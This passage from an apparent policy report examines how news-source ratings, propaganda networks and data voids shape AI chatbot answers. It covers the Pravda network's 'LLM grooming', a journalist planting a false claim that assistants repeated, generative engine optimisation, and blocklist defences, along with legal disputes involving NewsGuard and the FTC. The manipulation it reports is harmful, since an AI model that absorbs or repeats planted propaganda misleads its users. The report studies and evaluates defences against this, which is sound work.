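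Disclosure helps people who visit a site because they can allow for the owner's interests or politics. Someone who reads an AI answer doesn't see the site's About page. If the AI system uses only the site's rating score, a site that admits to a slant gains influence over the answer, and the reader gets no warning.

### Improvement or box-ticking

In January 2019, NewsGuard announced that more than 500 sites had improved their practices after it approached them. *More Than 500 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2019) first listed new corrections policies, details of ownership and financing, and contact information for staff. By October 2022, 2,141 of the 8,414 rated sites, or 25.4%, had made improvements. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-founder, told the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, that such changes had raised the share of sites with perfect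 scores from about 15% to about 20%.

"These publishers 'gamed' our system, but this is a feature, not a bug," Brill said in 2022. He argued that raters should want publishers to know their scores and improve them. Nieman Lab was less impressed by the first 500 sites, which it said had tweaked their online presence with some extra information.

NewsGuard's 2022 announcement gives 13 examples of changes at unnamed sites. Seven sites only disclosed information such as their owner, editor or point of view. One began to separate opinion from news. The other five made larger changes, and three of them started publishing corrections or did so more consistently. A French health site added a note to its homeopathy stories saying the science behind the treatments is unproven, which helps readers, although the stories stayed up. None of the 13 descriptions mentions a site that stopped publishing falsehoods.

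Both readings have support, and the count can't show which is right because NewsGuard didn't measure accuracy before and after the changes. A better test would have fact-checkers compare articles from both periods without knowing which period each came from. Box-ticking doesn't seem to have changed the ratings much overall, since *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, cites earlier research that found NewsGuard's scores stable over time.

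Some outlets have raised their NewsGuard ratings from red to green. An Italian daily did so by presenting news more responsibly, labelling opinion and disclosing its owner. MailOnline recovered its green rating in 2019 partly because a Daily Mail executive persuaded NewsGuard to weigh a few questionable headlines against the huge number of stories on the site. NewsGuard also named MailOnline among the outlets that had improved their practices, according to Press Gazette's *We were wrong*, so its count of improved sites may include some that gained points partly by winning an argument. A large publisher that can spare an executive for such talks has an advantage over a small one.

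### The Pravda network

Propagandists do not need to win such arguments. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that publish in dozens of languages and target 49 countries. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites do no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

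The American Sunlight Project suspected that the network was writing for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing so much propaganda that language models are likely to reproduce it.

NewsGuard tried to measure the effect in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025). It put 15 false claims from the Pravda network to ten chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six responses linked directly to Pravda articles containing false claims. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise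 that he had.

A third of the prompts came from the imaginary propagandist, so the 33.55% figure probably overstates the risk to an ordinary user. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. As in its other chatbot tests, NewsGuard was assessing companies it hopes to sell data to.

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that in May, chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, including cases where they gave no real answer. The comparable figure for March was about 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the May questions may have been easier.

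### Grooming or data voids

The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids* disputed the idea that Russia had groomed the chatbots. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

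The researchers blamed data voids, subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. Fourteen of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's own prompts, which were very specific. The other 20 came from prompts that closely matched Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argued that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on well-known subjects too. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts.

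The 5% figure calls for as much caution as NewsGuard's figure. It comes from only 13 prompts, and three of them were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, which probably lowered the average. Many of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing it were also poor. About ten treated its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can operate together. Lawfare treats both as causes of bad answers, and Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings. A propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event, such as a battle, because reputable newspapers won't have covered it. But the two problems suggest different remedies: developers should filter the training data if models absorb propaganda in training, while somebody has to publish a reliable page to fill a data void. The links to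 Pravda articles are evidence that chatbots found them in a search, but they can't show that the models had learned the claims in training.

### The NPR and NewsGuard experiment

Chatbots did fairly well in the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, debunking false, state-backed narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about 15 such narratives that had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, one question was neutral and one assumed the story was true. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

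To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI got no credit for its answer about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The answer attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

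The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's AI Overviews debunked the narratives most of the time, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also checked the ordinary search links, counting a failure only when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The links failed more often than the chatbots but less often than the summaries. Google objected to the method, partly on the grounds that people rarely ask such questions.

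NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every narrative in the test. If those or similar articles were online, the chatbots had something reliable to find, and claims that nobody has examined would be harder for them to assess. The sources still mattered, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about a working paper with a similar result, in which AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

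### Subjects that only propagandists cover

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the British rater the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), looked at these harder cases. GDI commissioned questions about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets have hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%, or roughly a third and a fifth of all their answers.

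One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. In one answer, Mistral said yes. Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's statement and added that it could find no independent confirmation. When the same question was put to Mistral eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so a single test of a chatbot can mislead.

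The think tank Demos studied how AI models responded to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under EU sanctions. Miller, who co-wrote the report, says in *AI Manipulation* that it covers 3,000 responses from five models. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that about one in six responses supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% debunked them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that this shows chatbots going along with leading questions, not that Russia rigged websites to deceive them.

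| Test | Systems | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 prompts, from famous claims to obscure ones | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 recent state narratives | About 75% debunked it |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models | Claims from one sanctioned group | 17% supported or amplified it |
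| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated it, often with a caveat |

The tests used different models and definitions of failure, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in their results. None of them measured how often people ask such questions, so we can't use them to estimate how much propaganda an ordinary user sees.

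### Planted pages and pages written by AI

Individuals and companies can exploit a data void, as governments can. In 2026 a journalist planted a false claim on a personal web page, and AI assistants repeated it. A completely invented claim is easy to spread this way because nobody has had a reason to deny it. A company that wants an AI system to recommend its product can exploit the same weakness in a small market, where few independent pages may compare the products.

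Businesses now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of making content more likely to appear in AI answers, much as search engine optimisation does for search results. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the trade and cites a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. Much of this work may be harmless, such as making a product's specifications easier to find. But *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions that some brands publish AI-written lists of the "best" products in their field and rank their own first.

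AI has also made it much easier to fill a data void. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services. They retrieved the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, though the share varied widely between services.

| Service | Citations to AI-generated pages |
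|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true figures may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of the 105 articles the researchers tested from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. That rate assumes all 105 were AI-generated. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. AI-written pages can be accurate, and the study didn't check whether these pages were.

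Only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages came from the 25 most-cited sites, which include Wikipedia and government sites. The rest were spread over thousands of sites that the services seldom cite. Raters are unlikely to have reviewed many of those sites, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings.

### Which defences hold up

Publishing the criteria makes it easier for outlets to meet them superficially, but keeping them secret doesn't prevent gaming. AI companies keep their ranking formulas secret, and the GEO trade has grown anyway, because a firm can run thousands of queries and see which pages the answers cite. A small newspaper can't afford to do that, so secrecy may favour publishers with money to spend on experiments. A rater could publish its criteria but not reveal which articles it will read or when, just as restaurant inspectors don't announce their visits. It could also give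 more weight to ongoing practices, such as correcting errors, than to features an outlet can add to a web page in an afternoon.

An organised group can flood an open vote. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the platform prevent this by choosing who takes part.

Fixed blocklists don't last long against a network that keeps adding domains. NewsGuard warned in its March 2025 report that if developers blocked every Pravda site, new ones could appear the next day. Some developers use blocklists anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose makers removed the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its training data. Others don't seem to apply even a short, well-known list. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without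 Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to material from sanctioned Russian outlets.

Frequent review works better for established outlets than for new ones. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* promises to update a rating immediately if a site changes owner, makes a high-profile error or launches a new domain with the same content. That should catch a respected site that a propagandist buys, but a new site has no rating until somebody notices it. Until then, how much it counts depends on the default weight for unrated sources.

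An allow-list automatically excludes new domains, but it also reduces coverage, as it did for the Icelandic archive, and it is only as safe as the sites on it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, so a system that trusted Wikipedia could take in the network's claims without retrieving pages from its websites. Weighting sources by type has a similar weakness. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave misleading health documents the labels of more reputable sources, reranking was less effective at keeping them out.

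GDI's experiment suggests that even a thorough blocklist may not improve the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. Presumably the same claims were available on sites that weren't on the list. GDI compiles exclusion lists itself and had hoped this one would help, which makes the result more convincing.

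Rating a whole outlet has a big advantage against the Pravda network, which publishes about 10,000 articles a day. NewsGuard scores the network at 7.5 out of 100, and a system that uses the score doesn't need to check any of those articles. But the network can replace its domains more easily than its stories. NewsGuard found 207 false claims in the network's millions of articles, and a system that checked articles against a list of those claims would still recognise them after the network had moved to new domains, though it would miss any claim invented since the list was last updated.

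Systems that weigh evidence for themselves are more vulnerable to sheer volume, because copies of a claim can look like independent confirmation. Such copies misled both the truth discovery formulas and the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. *Friends as Sensors* favors outlet ratings partly because checking content is hard at scale and open to manipulation.

The best answers in these tests traced a claim to its origin. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Claude pointed out that every report it had found on Volnoye led back to the Russian Defence Ministry. A system that does this can treat a thousand copies of a claim as one source, whatever sites they appear on. But AI systems don't yet do this reliably. Of the answers that repeated a claim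 in GDI's test, Claude's questioned or contradicted it 60% of the time and Mistral's only 20%.

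## Who can check the body that decides?

Any body that chooses sources can make mistakes or favour its friends, so somebody has to be able to challenge it. The most determined challenge to a rater so far has come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Its dispute with the rater NewsGuard shows the danger of relying on a regulator, because a regulator with enough power to check a rater can also punish it for its opinions.

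### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. On 20 May the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and required records from 2018 onward, including NewsGuard's rating methods, finances, customers and journalistic materials. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages but objected that the demand covered practically everything it had done since its founding.

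The FTC was also reviewing a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the six largest advertising groups. As a condition of approval, it barred the merged company from relying on ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". The order took effect in September 2025. Its wording closely describes NewsGuard's product, and NewsGuard says the FTC adopted it at the urging of Newsmax, which has one of NewsGuard's lowest scores among conservative outlets.

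NewsGuard sued in February 2026. To prove retaliation, it has to show that its speech is protected, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the government did so because of that speech. The company's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that NewsGuard's ratings are journalism, that the demand and the merger condition punish the company for those ratings, and that Ferguson's statements show this motive. It adds that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased, relying on Moody v. NetChoice, in which the Supreme Court said the government may not "un-bias" private expression.

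NewsGuard had earlier asked the FTC itself to withdraw the demand. Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the same investigation had 17 outstanding demands, sent to advertising agencies and trade associations as well as raters. He reasoned that NewsGuard's speech could not be why it received a demand, because the other recipients had not published what NewsGuard published. He added that legal costs are normal in any investigation and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published. He described his earlier remarks as ordinary statements about enforcement priorities.

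Several of the other recipients do similar work, which weakens the point about them. They include GDI, the watchdog Media Matters and, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026), the rater Ad Fontes. An investigation can be broad and still single out people who criticise the press. NewsGuard said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, which is a heavy burden for a small company even if such costs are normal. Ferguson was also ruling on a petition that accused him personally.

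### The case against the advertising agencies

The FTC set out its theory of collusion in April 2026, when it and eight states sued three other advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026), the six largest groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that advertisers spent through agencies in the United States in 2023. The FTC alleges that instead of competing over how best to keep clients' advertisements off unsuitable sites, they worked through two trade bodies to agree on a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that sites carrying "misinformation" fell below it. It says advertisers lost the benefit of competition and many conservative publishers lost revenue. The FTC quotes a trade association executive as saying that on safety, "media agencies have to put competition aside".

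The FTC's antitrust theory doesn't depend on whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing on a standard even if the standard is a good one. The FTC accuses NewsGuard and GDI of encouraging the practice and selling lists of sites to avoid, but it did not sue either of them.

No court has tested the evidence, because the three groups settled as soon as the FTC sued. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. *Ftc ad agency settlement trust safety* (2026), an unofficial copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that a judge dismissed a related lawsuit by X over an advertising boycott, finding that the alleged conspiracy "does not state an antitrust claim".

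The settlement with WPP covers more than collusion. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP from agreeing with competitors to restrict business with a publisher over its news or political content. It also bars WPP, acting alone, from directing advertising with lists or ratings based on political viewpoints, the accuracy of news or another organisation's journalistic standards. An advertiser can still ask WPP to use such a list, but WPP may not offer that client's list to another client. The order lasts ten years.

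The FTC could defend the wider ban by arguing that agencies that all bought the same ratings would end up with a common floor without agreeing on one. But the ban also stops an agency from competing by offering NewsGuard's ratings as its standard service. Ferguson cast the only vote to approve the case and the settlements, because the only other commissioner had recused himself. After a similar settlement with Havas, the FTC announced that all six groups were under such orders.

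On 16 April the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse by extending the Omnicom restriction to three more agencies. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have protected NewsGuard while the case continued. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, the judge found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not remedy.

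NewsGuard appealed immediately. It argues that the FTC restricts its speech by burdening its business financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer at a hearing what kind of harm the FTC had caused. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

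### How Media Matters stopped its investigation

The FTC sent demands to Media Matters and NewsGuard on the same day, and Media Matters did much better in court. It had reported in 2023 that X was placing companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation".

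The FTC asked the appeals court to suspend that decision, and two of the three judges refused. Their order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2025) relies on facts that NewsGuard may find hard to match. Media Matters had submitted sworn statements that other groups had stopped working with it and that it had avoided reporting on the FTC. Courts had already blocked similar demands from Texas and Missouri. The FTC had not said which law Media Matters might have broken, and Ferguson had hired senior staff who had publicly insulted the group. The judges stressed that their decision was preliminary and that the facts were presumably unique.

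The FTC withdrew this demand in April 2026 too, shortly after a difficult hearing on its appeal. Media Matters (2026) called the outcome a "complete and total victory" and says the FTC agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand and confirmed in writing that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation. But because the two sides agreed to end the appeal, the court never issued a full ruling that NewsGuard could rely on.

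The two organisations also needed different remedies. Media Matters wanted to stop an investigation that was interfering with its reporting. NewsGuard no longer faces a demand for records, but it has lost access to the agencies that place much of America's advertising. Courts often treat lost sales as harm that money can repair, but companies can rarely recover lost profits from the federal government.

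### What a ruling would mean for AI companies

The orders cover the purchase of advertising, so an AI company can still license ratings. A decision for NewsGuard could suspend the Omnicom condition and make it riskier for the FTC to attach a similar one to other deals, such as a merger between AI companies. If the court rules for the FTC, it might find only that NewsGuard had not shown the right kind of harm, which would leave the constitutional question open while the lawsuit continued.

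The FTC's theory of collusion would not obviously apply to an AI developer that decides alone to use NewsGuard's scores, because the developer has made no agreement with its competitors. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to cite sites scoring below 60, they would be doing something close to what the advertising groups allegedly did. A shared industry standard would therefore carry more legal risk than three secret ones, though it might look more accountable.

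Another unsettled question is whether a rating keeps its constitutional protection when a company sells it as data. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the FTC argued that licensing GDI's confidential list to paying clients is commercial activity, not journalism for the public. AI companies also get ratings through private licences. If a court accepted the FTC's argument, NewsGuard's published labels might have stronger protection than the same ratings in a developer's data feed. GDI sued over the FTC's demand in November 2025, but the FTC withdrew it the following April.

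Even a complete victory for NewsGuard would not show that its ratings are accurate or free of political bias. It also wouldn't give a badly rated newspaper a right of appeal, stop federal agencies from applying the neutrality rules in M-26-04 to the AI systems they buy, or require AI companies to reveal which ratings they use.

### Other lawsuits and inquiries

Outlets have had little success in court. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard in 2023 for defamation and for violating the First Amendment. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion, according to NewsGuard. The ruling protects honest criticism of the press, but it also makes it hard for an outlet to use libel law to correct a bad rating, even when an AI company treats the score as a measurement rather than an opinion.

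In December 2023, The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued the State Department. They argued that its Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign disinformation, had supported NewsGuard and GDI and so helped suppress the American press. A court can reasonably consider this claim because the First Amendment limits what a government may do through private organisations. But a victory could end only the government's support and would not change ratings that private customers paid for.

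Congressional committees have also questioned NewsGuard. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, the Small Business Committee's staff published a critical report in September 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing in early 2025. NewsGuard says the Oversight and Judiciary inquiries went no further after it supplied evidence that its ratings were nonpartisan. These inquiries can still affect who uses the ratings, because a company may prefer dropping a rater to answering questions from Congress.

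In December 2025 the US State Department went further and announced a visa ban on GDI's co-founder, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. A visa ban doesn't require officials to show that any rating was wrong, and it doesn't correct an outlet's bad rating.

### The deciders compared

The table compares the six kinds of decider as they work now. Practice varies within each group, especially among governments.

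| Decider | Is the list public? | Does it give reasons? | Can an outlet appeal? | Who can remove the decider? | Who can audit the effect on answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional raters | Varies; NewsGuard's scores go to subscribers, GDI's list is confidential | NewsGuard does, in detail | Usually only to the rater | Customers, by cancelling | The AI company that uses the ratings |
| AI developers | Rarely | General principles only | No formal route | Owners and boards; users can leave | The developer; outsiders can only test answers |
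| Governments | China's is; the US and EU have none | Seldom in China | Little chance in China; EU platforms must hear recognised outlets before removing posts | Voters, in a democracy | Officials, if they require tests from companies |
| Open communities and the public | Wikipedia's is | Yes, in public discussions; surveys give only scores | Anyone can bring new evidence to Wikipedia | Nobody outside; new participants can change the majority | Anyone for Wikipedia itself; only the developer for an AI system that uses its list |
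| Users and deploying institutions | Users know their own; institutions may hide theirs | Rarely | Only by asking the institution | The user, or whoever runs the institution | The institution, by testing with and without its list |
| No rater of outlets | There is no list | The answer may show its evidence, but not the model's learned preferences | No | Only the developer, by changing the model | Researchers, if they can change the source labels a model sees |

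Wikipedia is the most open, and an elected government is the easiest to remove. Neither advantage helps an outlet find out why an AI system left it out of an answer. Someone at The New York Times can read NewsGuard's label and dispute it, but usually only the company that runs the AI system can tell whether the score affected the answer.

### Rules for a source list

Einarsson and colleagues published Evrópuvefur's list of preferred sites. A developer could go further by keeping a dated log of every addition, removal and change of weight, much as Wikipedia keeps the history of its source list. A log would have shown when xAI told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump. The main objection is that a public list is easier to game. A propagandist who knows which sites an AI system trusts can buy one, imitate one or try to place articles on one. A developer could publish the sites and its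 reasons but keep its tests for manipulation private, since secrecy offers only partial protection, as the growth of the GEO trade shows.

Notice and appeal would help outlets more directly. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, with its 24-hour right of reply, offers a model. An AI company could notify a newspaper before blocking it or sharply lowering its weight, and have someone who did not make the decision hear the appeal. But appeals would be hard to handle at scale. If only 1% of the 83,533 sites in Yang's data appealed each year, the company would have more than 800 cases. Propagandists could also file appeals in bulk to keep their sites in use. Limiting appeals to deliberate exclusions would reduce the workload, but would leave outlets without a remedy when a model's learned preferences kept them out.

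A developer could also rely on several raters. Science Feedback and Lin et al. have both shown how to combine ratings, so that one organisation's error doesn't determine how an outlet is treated. The objection is that a combined score hides who is responsible. An outlet would have to find out which of six raters had lowered its score, and any bias they all shared would remain. Publishing each rater's score separately would make an appeal easier, but some licences don't allow this.

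AI answers could carry labels for readers. The think tank IPPR has called for "nutrition labels" on AI-generated news to show what kinds of source an answer draws on. The expert labels that Einarsson and colleagues propose would serve a similar purpose. But most people may ignore the labels, as Aslett and colleagues' experiment with NewsGuard's shields suggests. A label that describes only the cited pages also omits what a filter excluded. A short statement such as "This service searches only 94 approved sites" would be more useful.

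An outside auditor could measure what the filter excludes by putting 10,000 questions to the AI system with its source rules on and again with them off. If a newspaper appeared in 130 answers without the rules and 40 with them, the rules would have removed it from 90 of the 130 answers, or 69%. The auditor would need to run both versions at the same time and repeat the test, since RÚV went from no citations to 50 between Icelandic runs only days apart. Reviewers who didn't know which version they were reading could then judge whether the rules had improved the answers.

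The FTC's settlement with WPP provides this kind of oversight for advertising. WPP must report how often publishers appear on the politically based exclusion lists it applies for clients, and an independent monitor takes complaints from outsiders. The main objection to audits is that the auditor also depends on someone. WPP pays the monitor's salary, FTC staff must approve the appointment, and the FTC's chairman can end the monitoring early. An AI company's auditor could likewise face pressure from the company that pays it and from a regulator with views about the press.
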